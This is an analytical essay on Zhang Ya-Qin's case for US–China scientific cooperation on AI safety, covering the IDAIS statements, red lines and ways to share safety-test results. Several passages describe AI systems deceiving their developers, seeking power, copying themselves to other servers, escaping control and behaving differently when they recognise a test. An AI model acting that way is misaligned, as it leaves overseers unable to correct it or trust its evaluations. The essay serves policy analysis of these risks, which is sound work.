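# Zhang Ya-Qin's case for US–China scientific cooperation on AI safety

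## Who Zhang Ya-Qin is and where he has argued for cooperation

Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Before moving to the university in 2020, he spent more than twenty years as a technology executive, first at Microsoft and then at Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company. Since 2023 he has argued, both in his own words and in statements signed with other scientists, for international work on AI safety, the research and rules intended to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. His argument is roughly that the worst dangers of AI would reach every country, so Chinese and Western scientists should work on them together, whatever their governments are competing over.

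Zhang has argued for cooperation mainly through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that end in jointly signed statements. He started it in October 2023 with Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Bengio both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

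### From Microsoft to Baidu to Tsinghua

Zhang joined Microsoft in 1998 and stayed for sixteen years. He was managing director of Microsoft Research Asia, the company's research laboratory in Beijing, and chairman of Microsoft China, according to his official biography, Tsinghua AIR's *Ya-Qin Zhang*. The Committee of 100's *Ya-Qin Zhang*, a profile from an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, also lists him as a corporate vice president at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington.

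Zhang was president of Baidu from September 2014 to October 2019 and ran its self-driving, cloud computing and new-business divisions. Those dates come from *Ya-Qin Zhang*, a profile by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), where he is an academic member. He still chairs the alliance of more than 200 partners around Apollo, an open platform for autonomous driving.

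In 2020 he and Wei-Ying Ma founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), according to Tsinghua AIR's *Research Team*. AIR does applied research. Ma's group, for example, works on drug discovery and on generative AI for biology and chemistry. The institute has set up a joint research centre on large models with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It also lists Turing laureates at two American universities, Berkeley and Cornell, on its advisory committee.

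Recent documents call Zhang the "founding dean" of AIR. The phrase alone is weak evidence that his role has changed, because the organisers of the first IDAIS meeting already used it in October 2023. AIR's own news reports, however, do show a change. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), an account of that year's meeting in Venice, calls him dean (院长). Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an account of the London meeting, calls him founding dean (创始院长). Perhaps he has handed the daily running of the institute to someone else, but the biography names no successor, so "chair professor and founding dean" is the safe title to use.

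Zhang's career helps explain why Western researchers and Chinese officials and executives both listen to him. He ran laboratories for an American company and belongs to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He is also a former president of Baidu, a Tsinghua professor and a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He is hard to dismiss as an opponent of the technology, because he has spent his working life building and selling it. But he also sits on the boards of four public companies and chairs an industry alliance, so a sceptic could argue that he has a commercial interest in keeping scientific exchange between the two countries open. It is unclear from his record how much weight that objection deserves, and his argument has to be judged on its premises either way.

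### What a track-two dialogue can do

IDAIS is a track-two dialogue, in which experts from different countries talk without negotiating for their governments. Official negotiations are called track one. Track-two dialogues are common between China and the United States, and they cover other subjects besides AI. In October 2025, for instance, former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and companies in both countries met off the record in Beijing for four days to discuss semiconductors and other digital economy issues. The meeting was the eighth in its series and produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

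A text like this does not bind Washington or Beijing, despite the word "agreement". Its signatories cannot promise that a government will pass a law, pay for a laboratory or let inspectors in. IDAIS has had signatories from ByteDance and from Anthropic, the American AI company, but a signature from a researcher at either company would not normally commit the employer. Participants in such talks can say things that a diplomat could not say without instructions, find out which wording the other side can accept, and report the result to officials at home, who may or may not use it.

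That modest function matters more when the two governments are not holding official talks. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the governments last held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, and that their presidents agreed in May 2026 to start a new one. Three of the five IDAIS meetings took place between those dates.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons and which shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The formats are similar, but the comparison is generous to IDAIS on results, because Pugwash had been running for nearly four decades when it won the prize and IDAIS has been running for three years.

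### How the International Dialogues on AI Safety work

FAR.AI, a research organisation, ran the first meeting with the Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. Its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), lists Zhang as one of the four conveners. The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk co-founded, now supports the series. It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories and usually works with a partner: the Berggruen Institute in Venice, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory in Shanghai, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in London.

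The two-day Beijing meeting of March 2024 is a good example of the procedure. On the first day, the scientists presented their research agendas to one another in private, discussed possible systems of regulation with governance specialists, and agreed on a statement. On the second, they presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's page on the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. That is the organisers' own account, and officials can express enthusiasm in a meeting without committing to anything, but it does show that the text reached people in government within a day. The scientists did much the same in Shanghai. In Venice the audience was international and included Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland.

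| Meeting | Date and place | Subject | Zhang's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023, Ditchley Park | Coordinated global action on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time | Convened and signed |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Red lines: things that AI systems must never do or be able to do | Signed |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good, something that benefits every country whether or not it helped to pay | Took part and signed |
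| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their developers and could escape human control | Signed |
| London | 17–19 April 2026, Royal Society | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors, people or groups without a government's authority | Took part and signed |

FAR.AI's page lists the first meeting under 31 October, but that is the date of the press release. The release, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), says the scientists met "earlier this month". They met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Noema mistakenly places the meeting at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI Safety Summit shortly afterwards.

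The published lists of signatories do not quite match. FAR.AI's list marks Zhang as a signatory for Oxford, Beijing and Venice only, but it is incomplete for Shanghai, where it also omits Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, a copy of the series' own website, lists all three men under the Shanghai statement. That copy omits Zhang from the Venice list, although FAR.AI includes him and Tsinghua AIR reports that he took part. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names him as a signatory of the London declaration.

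According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a small group of Chinese scientists had been worrying about AI safety since the late 2010s, before the series began, and in 2023 senior figures from China's AI community began to appear in international forums on the subject. Some of them signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco released that May. The one-sentence statement calls for the world to treat that risk as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Carnegie's account describes the circle in which Zhang moved but does not establish whether he signed.

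### What he has argued elsewhere

Two weeks after the Beijing meeting, on 24 March 2024, Zhang spoke at the China Development Forum, a yearly conference where a research centre of China's cabinet brings together officials, foreign executives and scholars. He described several kinds of risk from AI and made five long-term suggestions. The last was to draw red lines for AI development. He cited the consensus that the scientists had just reached in Beijing and urged all countries to treat those lines as a common concern. This account comes from the organiser's summary, the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024).

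In the summary of that session, Zhang spoke about countries in general. Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua who has also signed IDAIS statements, tied AI governance directly to relations between Beijing and Washington. He said that China and the United States had to cooperate on AI governance, and he criticised the American policy of restricting access to key technologies. Li Cheng of the University of Hong Kong also called on the two powers to act together.

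Zhang (2024) argued for international cooperation again in *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI"), dated 6 June, the fullest text under his own name. The last of its five governance proposals calls for joint laboratories and research projects across borders, common technical standards, and a mechanism for countries to coordinate on matters such as data privacy and security. The proposal does not name the United States or China. Most of the essay is about where large models are heading and when driverless cars will arrive, and cooperation comes at the very end. In this text, at least, Zhang treats cooperation as part of a programme for developing AI and shows no wish to stop the technology.

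Zhang's most recent major appearance was at the Boao Forum for Asia, a conference on the Chinese island of Hainan. On 25 March 2026, he told a session there that 2026 could be called the first year of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and that every agent must have a clearly responsible party behind it, according to GMT8 Press' *This year can be called the first year of AI intelligent entities* (2026). His remarks on liability repeat a proposal he made in 2024 and don't address cooperation between countries.

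Zhang also regularly attends other gatherings. AIR's biography mentions Davos, the United Nations and the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC, as well as a seat on the World Economic Forum's AI council. The World Economic Forum's profile, *Zhang Ya-Qin*, lists his posts and honours. These entries show that he has access to such places, but not what he argued there.

### His own words and his signatures

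Zhang's own essays and speeches support different conclusions about his views than the joint statements he signed. He chose the subjects, order and emphasis of the essays and speeches, so they show what he believes and what he cares about most. They vary in quality, since the June 2024 essay is his own text, the China Development Forum record is an organiser's condensation, and the Boao remarks come from a short news item in translation. The joint statements were negotiated among dozens of people with different views, any of whom may have wanted stronger or weaker wording. Zhang's signature shows that he was willing to endorse a statement as a whole, but not that he wrote a given line or would have made the same point if asked for his own views. His role in founding IDAIS is further evidence of his commitment to the talks, but weaker evidence of his views on any particular clause.

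The difference between the statements Zhang endorsed and his own essay and speech matters most for claims about US–China rivalry. The Venice signatories asked states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area", separate from their strategic competition over AI capabilities. The London signatories wrote that leading AI powers, "the US and China in particular", have a special responsibility to coordinate. Neither point appears in Zhang's June 2024 essay or in the record of his speech that March, where he favoured cooperation among countries without discussing the rivalry.

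The scientists in Beijing wanted red lines prohibiting AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, or that seek power. Three months later, Zhang proposed both prohibitions in an essay he signed alone, so it is fairly safe to call them his own views.

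## The dangers he describes and the remedies he proposes

Zhang gave his clearest account of AI risk in his speech at the China Development Forum in March 2024. According to the China Development Research Foundation, he expected people to use AI on a large scale in every major field within five years, and he described three levels of risk. The first is in the information world, where AI produces errors and false information. The risk grows at the second level, when AI enters physical machines and living bodies. The third level arises when AI connects to economic, financial, military and power systems.

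### From false text to failing power grids

Large models already hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods. If a chatbot invents a court ruling, a lawyer who checks the citation loses a few minutes. If the model in a driverless car fails to recognise a cyclist, someone may die before anyone can catch the error. Yicai, a Chinese financial news service, reported that Zhang mentioned robots, drones and brain–computer interfaces, which connect software directly to the human brain. He thought the risk was still manageable at the time but would rise quickly as AI entered machines and bodies. A model that wrongly forecast electricity demand could black out a whole region, including people who had never used AI.

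In a 2023 interview with a Tsinghua alumni magazine, Zhang had already advised banks and the operators of critical systems to be conservative about using AI (Zhong 2023, *将价值观放在技术之上拥抱AI*, "Embracing AI by putting values above technology"). He reasoned that people often know what a model does without knowing why.

These three levels cover accidents well but have little to do with loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. That danger is much more prominent in the texts Zhang signed with others. The scientists at the first IDAIS meeting, near Oxford, wrote of "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In his interview with Zhong, Zhang said he thought it unlikely that self-aware robots would take control of people, as they do in Hollywood films. He also doubted that AI would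 ever have feelings or consciousness, though he called this a matter of belief.

Zhang could dismiss the film plot and still take loss of control seriously, because loss of control does not require consciousness. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) describes how it could result from an ordinary engineering failure. Developers train a system with a reward signal that captures only part of what they want, and the system learns to pursue whatever that signal rewards. A capable system might then acquire money, influence people or copy itself to other servers, because each would help it reach that target. Zhang is one of the paper's 25 authors, and Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management also names him as a co-author of the final version, which *Science* published on 20 May 2024.

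### What one country could do alone

Zhang's first proposal at the forum was to label digital people and other AI-generated agents, much as publishers label advertisements. A single government could require this of every company in its market. A scammer abroad would ignore the rule, so labels would mainly help people recognise honest companies' agents.

He also wanted a register linking each robot or agent to a person, company or other legal entity responsible for what it does. He had explained the idea to Zhong in 2023 with the example of a driverless car that crashes. The user, the software company and the insurer would share the liability, and the machine would have none. A country could register the robots on its streets roughly as it registers cars. Software agents are harder to register this way, because an agent running on a foreign server may have no owner whom local courts can reach.

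Zhang's third proposal was to supervise models by grade, with different rules for those that act in the physical world or in biological systems. In his June 2024 essay, he asked for strict safety standards in medicine and driving, and for tests of a model's accuracy, response speed, resource use and privacy protection. National regulators already do similar work for drugs and cars. But a government could still be reluctant to be strict, particularly with the most capable models, if it feared that its own companies would fall behind foreign competitors.

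His fourth proposal is for governments and companies to fund more research on AI risk. They can also do this without waiting for other countries, and they would get useful results even if those countries spent nothing.

Red lines, the last of his proposals, depend most on other states. A government can forbid its own laboratories to build an AI system that copies itself without permission, but it cannot stop a foreign laboratory from building one. Zhang made much the same point to Zhong when explaining why he had not signed a 2023 open letter. The letter called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. He said that if one company paused, others might not, and that one country could not stop another from carrying on.

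By June 2024 he had merged labels and registration into one proposal and made international coordination a separate one. In the March summary, coordination appears only under red lines. The change made cooperation more prominent in his programme, although China could still carry out most of his proposals domestically.

In the June essay, Zhang also expects developers to build agents that upgrade and optimise themselves to a high degree, but one of his red lines forbids AI systems to improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. The two statements are compatible only because the red line allows self-improvement that humans approve and assist. Zhang does not specify whether an engineer must approve every change, which would make the rule strict and probably slow, or whether one general permission could cover months of automatic upgrades, in which case the rule would forbid almost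 nothing.

### Ten percent or one third

Zhang's own figure for spending on risk research is much lower than the one in the joint texts that carry his name.

| Text | Zhang's part | Who should pay | Share for safety or risk research |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Oxford statement, October 2023 | Convened the meeting and signed | Leading AI developers, and government agencies for academic and non-profit work | At least one third of AI research and development (R&D) spending, with government funding in at least the same proportion |
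| China Development Forum, 24 March 2024 | His own speech | AI developers | 10 percent of their funds |
| *Science* paper, 20 May 2024 | One of 25 authors | Major technology companies and public funders | At least one third of their AI R&D budgets |
| Essay, 6 June 2024 | Sole author | Companies, national foundations and research institutes | 10 percent or more of their investment in large models |

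The organiser's summary of the March speech includes no number. The 10 percent figure comes from Yicai's report the following day, and Zhang gives the same figure in his June essay. At Oxford, speaking for himself, he had said only that governments and companies should "invest heavily" in safety research.

The dates make it unlikely that Zhang simply changed his mind. He endorsed one third in October 2023, said 10 percent in March, endorsed one third again in May and returned to 10 percent less than three weeks later.

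Part of the gap may come from what each percentage refers to. The figure in the joint texts is a share of R&D spending, while the figure in the essay is a share of all investment in large models, which might include chips and data centres. Suppose a company invests $10 billion in large models and spends $3 billion of it on R&D. Ten percent of the investment is $1 billion, which is a third of the R&D budget and therefore matches the share proposed in the joint texts. But if the whole $10 billion counts as R&D, a third is about $3.3 billion, more than three times what Zhang proposes. He doesn't define investment, so we can't tell how far apart the two proposals are.

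Another possible explanation is that Zhang wanted a number that the officials and executives at the forum would not reject at once, but this is a guess. The simplest reading is still that he asks for less when he speaks alone. Even 10 percent would probably be a large increase. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications deal with safety, although a share of publications is a poor measure of a share of money.

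### The comparison with uranium and radium

Zhang's comparison of AI with radioactive materials is gloomier in its English version than in the original interview. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) quote him as saying that every technology is like nuclear technology, and that it might have been best if humankind had never discovered uranium and radium. They add in brackets that he is referring to AI.

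Zhong asked how scientists should decide which uses of AI to encourage and which to guard against. Zhang replied that this difficulty applied to all technologies. He mentioned uranium and radium, then medical imaging, which helps people, and nuclear weapons, which could destroy them. He said that countries had banned chemical and biological weapons because the major powers reached a consensus, and that gene editing now had clear legal limits too. He concluded that technologies need clear basic rules. He also worried about AI in particular because nobody can fully predict what a generative model will produce.

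In the remark, Zhang is arguing for rules among the major powers, and it is weak evidence that he wishes AI had never been invented. He is too hopeful about the history of nuclear weapons. He said that legislation had followed for them as well, but nine countries still have them. Chemical and biological weapons are a better precedent for an outright ban.

In the same interview he said that he had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which concerns the risk of human extinction from AI. The list of signatories confirms this, though the Carnegie Endowment's account of the period leaves it open. He told Zhong that AI research could bring catastrophe if it got out of control, and that governments, companies and universities would take the problem seriously only if they were aware of it.

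### A conditional ban and a two-day working week

In October 2025 Zhang signed a much stronger text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Asia Business Daily's news report on the release, *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, lists Zhang and Andrew Yao among the signatories.

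His reason for refusing to sign the pause letter in 2023 seems to count against signing this statement too, because a country that cannot stop its rivals from training the next model cannot stop them from building superintelligence either. Perhaps two years of meetings with Western scientists had made him more hopeful about agreement between states. He may also have signed mainly to give a public warning, since the institute says its aim is to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A warning can be useful even if no government acts on it, which is close to the reason he gave for signing the extinction statement.

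A few months later, Zhang predicted in an interview that robots could outnumber people by around 2035. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, reported the interview in 2026. He was also optimistic that in about ten years people might work only two days a week without a fall in salary. He added that the outcome would depend on governance, ethics and human choices as well as technology.

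He explained the robot forecast to Chen Zishuai of the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, at the Boao Forum. He said that in ten years robots would have mature "brains" and better materials for their limbs, and would cost about as much as mobile phones, so everyone would want one and be able to afford it.

None of this contradicts the statement he signed, which opposes superintelligence. Robots that drive, translate and clean could shorten the working week without outperforming every human at nearly everything, and the institute introduces the statement by welcoming AI tools that improve health and prosperity.

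The two are harder to keep apart in practice. In June 2024 Zhang forecast artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, within 15 to 20 years. He and his co-authors wrote in the *Science* paper that there is no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level. If both claims are right, the companies that build his general-purpose robots will come close to what the statement would prohibit, and someone will have to decide when they must stop. The statement names no body to do this and gives no method for measuring scientific consensus or public support.

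The robot forecast also makes his second level of risk more serious. Zhang told the *Global Times* that about 80 percent of the "brain" would be the same in all robots. A fault in that shared part could affect millions of machines at once. A register of owners would show who is responsible for each robot, but it would not prevent the fault. Regulators would therefore have to test the shared model before anyone installed it.

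At the forum, Zhang said that people should develop AI and govern it at the same time, a slogan that resembles the Chinese government's pairing of development and security. This approach suits driverless cars, because a regulator can study early accidents and tighten the rules before many cars are on the road. It would not work for superintelligence, because the statement on superintelligence requires proof of safety before development starts. Zhang can hold both positions if the slogan applies to ordinary applications but not to anything that crosses the red lines, and his speech included both the slogan and the red lines.

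He then needs a reliable way to tell when a system is approaching a red line. Bengio and colleagues suggest rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, so governments could let development continue but be ready to halt it. They also warn that current tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. They therefore want large safety margins and want developers to prove their systems are safe. Under this approach, governments would have to restrict some systems before anyone could show they were dangerous.

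## The argument for keeping safety research apart from rivalry

A government has a reason not to restrict its own AI companies if it cannot find out whether foreign companies face similar limits. In September 2024, Zhang and other scientists meeting in Venice proposed a way to start on this problem while the rivalry continues. In the English text that Tsinghua AIR published, they asked states to treat AI safety as an area for academic and technical cooperation, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition on development of AI capabilities".

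Zhang does not lay out the argument step by step in his main essay or speeches, but four premises for it appear in his remarks and the texts he signed.

1. Catastrophic harm from AI crosses borders. The Venice signatories based their proposals on "the global nature of these risks". Zhang came close to this in his own March 2024 speech, when he urged all countries to treat red lines as a common concern.
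2. No country can prevent that harm alone. Here Zhang's own words are the best source, since he told Zhong in 2023 that one country could not stop another from training more powerful models.
3. Rivals can share some safety work without changing who leads in AI. The Oxford signatories wanted advances in safety "shared widely", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The fullest defence comes from Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda that Zhang helped to plan.
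4. Scientists can agree before governments do, and their agreement can move governments. The Beijing signatories wrote that scientific and governmental coordination during the Cold War "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe", a line that the organisers reproduce in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

Someone could accept that the danger is global and too big for any one state to handle, and still think cooperation is hopeless. The argument therefore depends heavily on what rivals can safely share and how much influence scientists have.

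### What a global public good is

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can shut others out of the benefit. A global public good meets both conditions worldwide. The eradication of smallpox is a clear example, because no country could keep another from living in a world without the virus.

The Oxford signatories already called AI safety "a global public good" in October 2023. The Chinese version of their sentence more loosely describes safety as a common interest of the whole world (全球的共同利益), while the Chinese text from Venice uses the economists' term for a global public good, 全球公共产品. A common interest is not necessarily a public good, because two countries can have a common interest in a trade deal that shuts out everyone else.

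Whether AI safety passes the tests depends on the part in question. The absence of AI-caused catastrophes passes easily, and so does published research. If a team in Beijing publishes a way to detect when a model is deceiving its testers, a laboratory in California can use it the next day without depriving the Beijing team of it.

If a company builds a filter that blocks requests for help with making a virus, it can keep the design secret, and the filter protects only that company's model. People elsewhere are only a little safer if an attacker can switch to another model. If nine companies installed excellent filters and a tenth published an open-weight model with none, attackers would use that one.

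Research and safeguards therefore need different kinds of cooperation. One successful research team can be enough for everybody, and the difficulty is deciding who pays for it. Safeguards need nearly every developer to take part, including the most careless. Exempting academic and technical work from the rivalry therefore helps research much more than safeguards. The Venice signatories seem to have recognised this, because they also wanted an international body to ensure that states adopt minimum safety measures.

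Countries may be tempted to free-ride on a public good, enjoying the benefit without helping to pay. If a research programme cost $10 billion and spared the United States and China $8 billion of damage each, neither would fund it alone, because the country that paid would lose $2 billion, although together they would gain $6 billion. Splitting the cost works only if each country believes that the other will pay its half.

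Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that disclosure has the same problem. A laboratory that reports a failure makes others safer, but it bears the burden itself and may show attackers where it is weak. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke cites figures from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, showing that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluation results alongside any release over the past year. Some of the others may have run tests without publishing the results, which is roughly what one would expect given these incentives.

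In Beijing and again in Venice, the scientists proposed a penalty that would make access to markets depend on meeting global safety standards. This could work, because countries can deny a free-rider access to their markets even if they cannot stop it from benefiting from a safer world. But trade restrictions are already among the main tools the US and China use against each other. A voluntary arrangement is easier to keep apart from that rivalry, although countries can also free-ride on it more easily.

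### From red lines to cyber defence

At Oxford the scientists wanted governments to register powerful models and to shut down at once any system, with all its copies, that crossed a red line. They did not list the red lines. The Beijing signatories supplied five in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- No AI system should copy itself, or make itself more capable, unless people have explicitly approved this and are helping.
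- None should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- None should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- None should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

The rule on deception protects the other four, because a safety test is worthless if the system can fool the tester. Most of the rules concern what a system can do, so regulators would have to test for those abilities before release. The rule on seeking power concerns what a system does, and a regulator might notice a breach only afterwards. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers.

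At the Venice meeting, scientists discussed enforcement and made three proposals, according to the organisers' press note, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). First, under emergency agreements, national safety authorities would register models, report incidents to one another, and agree in advance on warning signs and on what to do in a crisis. Second, developers of the most capable models would have to present a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Ordinary tests would not be enough because they give only a rough picture of a model. Third, global funds would pay for research on safety and on verification, the methods for one party to check that another is keeping a safety commitment.

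In Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories addressed AI systems that deceive people or evade control. They wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety efforts. They asked for red lines that countries could verify, with an international body to coordinate the checking. They also asked for systems to be designed for safety from the start.

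The London statement of April 2026 is narrower and more urgent. Its signatories, again including Zhang, expected non-state actors with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They added, in the text published by Tsinghua AIR, that "some damage is now likely". They wanted a legal compact against cyberattacks, stronger than voluntary promises, that would require models to be tested before release and delay the release of dangerous ones. To prevent biological misuse, they wanted mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and asked developers of open-weight models to filter dangerous biology out of the training data.

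The signatories said the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. Threats from non-state actors are a sensible place to start, because both governments have reason to fear a criminal gang that can shut down hospitals, even if they don't trust each other.

Over these three years the scientists moved from calling for bans on future systems towards calling for defences against existing ones. They said current AI was by then at or near two of the Beijing red lines, those on deception and cyberattacks. Yet in London they asked for tests, delays and better defences, and did not repeat the Oxford demand for immediate shutdown. Perhaps they thought no government would agree to it. The change does suggest that acting on a red line is harder than announcing it when a valuable product reaches it.

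### Harm at home and the value of a lead

Many harms from AI stay within one country. A driverless car that fails in Shenzhen or San Francisco does local damage, as an opinion piece in China Daily points out, and each country can handle it under its own liability rules. Much of what Zhang says about risk when he speaks for himself concerns such harms. Even a regional blackout, one of his most serious examples, could be a disaster for one country and hardly affect its neighbours.

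The premise holds because it covers only catastrophic harm that spreads. Malicious code and engineered viruses spread, and a system that had escaped control could copy itself to servers abroad. A local accident can also do damage elsewhere; the London signatories gave the example of Chernobyl, which set back the nuclear industry worldwide. But the case for cooperation covers far fewer risks than Zhang lists, and he would do better to say so.

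A leading state may also trust its lead more than any agreement. President Trump has warned that regulation could let China overtake the United States and has repeatedly said that the nation that leads "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). This view has some merit. The London signatories themselves wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access to powerful models so that the defenders could fix weaknesses before attackers got the same tools, which works only if careful developers are ahead.

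But the lead is short. In the second edition of the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. If a leading company discovers a dangerous ability in its model in January, anyone may be able to download a model with the same ability by the following January. The company's government has at most about a year to protect its hospitals and power grids, and foreign systems that its economy depends on may still be exposed. A lead is worth having, but it only delays this kind of harm.

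ABC News reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and also wrote that slowing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation. These views are compatible, but China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". An appeal for cooperation is hard to separate from the rivalry when it appears in the same essay as a plan to slow the other side down.

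### What rivals can afford to share

Zhang's role in the Singapore Consensus changed between its two editions. In 2025 he was one of eight members of the planning committee that designed the consultation draft. In 2026 other people led the writing, and he was one of fourteen members of a steering committee that received the draft for comment, as did the conference participants. The first edition is therefore somewhat better evidence of what he thinks, although he signed neither edition and more than 100 participants could comment on the 2025 draft too.

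Both editions use the idea of "areas of mutual interest". Song and colleagues defined these in 2025 as research and information that it would be in developers' own interest to share widely. They compared AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but collaborate on aviation safety. Their examples for AI include risk evaluations, standards for managing risk, and some methods of verification.

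The 2026 definition is more cautious. Bengio and colleagues describe work on which developers have "minimal downside risks in collaborating", with an exception for sensitive intellectual property. A company might lose nothing by sharing a result but still have no particular reason to share it.

Safety research can also reveal a model's capabilities or improve them. A hard test of hacking ability shows how good a model is at hacking and partly how it succeeds. A method that makes AI agents follow instructions reliably makes them more useful to customers and to armies. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that worries about reliability and security are a leading obstacle to adopting agents. If they are right, whoever removes that obstacle will sell more agents, so sharing the solution could affect who leads.

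The aircraft comparison does not help much here, because Boeing and Airbus are commercial rivals, while the United States and China each have to worry that the other might put shared safety research to military use.

Zhang's argument requires only that some safety work be safe to share, and some clearly is. Two governments can agree on the level of risk at which a model needs extra safeguards without telling each other how to build one. But some of the most important research may not be safe to share. The Oxford signatories wrote that adequate safety would require "immense research progress", including systems that demonstrably do what their designers intend. Progress of that kind would also make AI products better.

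### Testing a model for cyberattack ability

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute both test whether new models can break into computer networks. Each builds a sealed copy of a hospital's network and gives a model fifty attempts to reach the patient records. The two governments have agreed to delay any model that succeeds at least ten times while defenders repair the weaknesses. An American model succeeds fourteen times.

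| Information | What a cautious government would do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The type of attack tested and the agreed limit of ten | Share | Both sides need comparable tests, and neither item shows how to attack |
| That the model exceeded the limit | Share | The other side can prepare for similar models |
| The exact score of fourteen | Withhold | It shows how far the developer has got |
| The test tasks and their solutions | Withhold | Developers could train models to pass |
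| The instructions and tools that helped the model succeed | Withhold | They would also help an attacker |
| Unrepaired flaws that the model found in real software | Tell whoever maintains the software | A rival could use them before the repair |
| Signs that criminals are using such a model | Share | Both countries may be targets |
| The model's weights | Withhold | They are the product itself |

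Some of these choices are less clear-cut in practice. Bengio and colleagues want testers to document how they drew out a model's best performance, because a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless. The American institute could report that its testers worked for 200 hours and gave the model hacking tools, without sharing the instructions they wrote. The Chinese institute would learn that the test was serious but could not repeat it.

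It would also have to take the result on trust. The Venice signatories hoped to solve this with independent audits, software that records what developers do, and eventually mechanisms built into AI chips. Bengio and colleagues still list such chip mechanisms among research priorities, so governments cannot yet rely on them to prove that a rival is keeping its word without exposing that rival's secrets.

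The need for verification is also lopsided. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, so an American institute can download one and test it without asking. Most American frontier models are closed, and ABC News notes that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access in China. So Chinese testers would gain more from a formal exchange of results, and American companies would have more to reveal. Washington might reasonably ask for something in return, such as testing before Chinese companies release a model's weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards.

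An auditor could verify that a developer reported its test score truthfully, but the score could still be wrong, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, found so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not offer reliable evidence of the model's real alignment. Better ways of hiding from a model that it is being tested would therefore be among the most useful things for the two institutes to share.

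### Whether governments follow the scientists

In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an article on the website of Tsinghua's own security studies centre, Dong (2025) complains that experts identify common risks and sign declarations, and then the world goes back to competing "the moment the panels end". Dong argues that defining the risk has itself become part of the competition. American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes Silicon Valley companies look indispensable, while China's phrase "AI safety is a global public good" challenges Western dominance of the subject.

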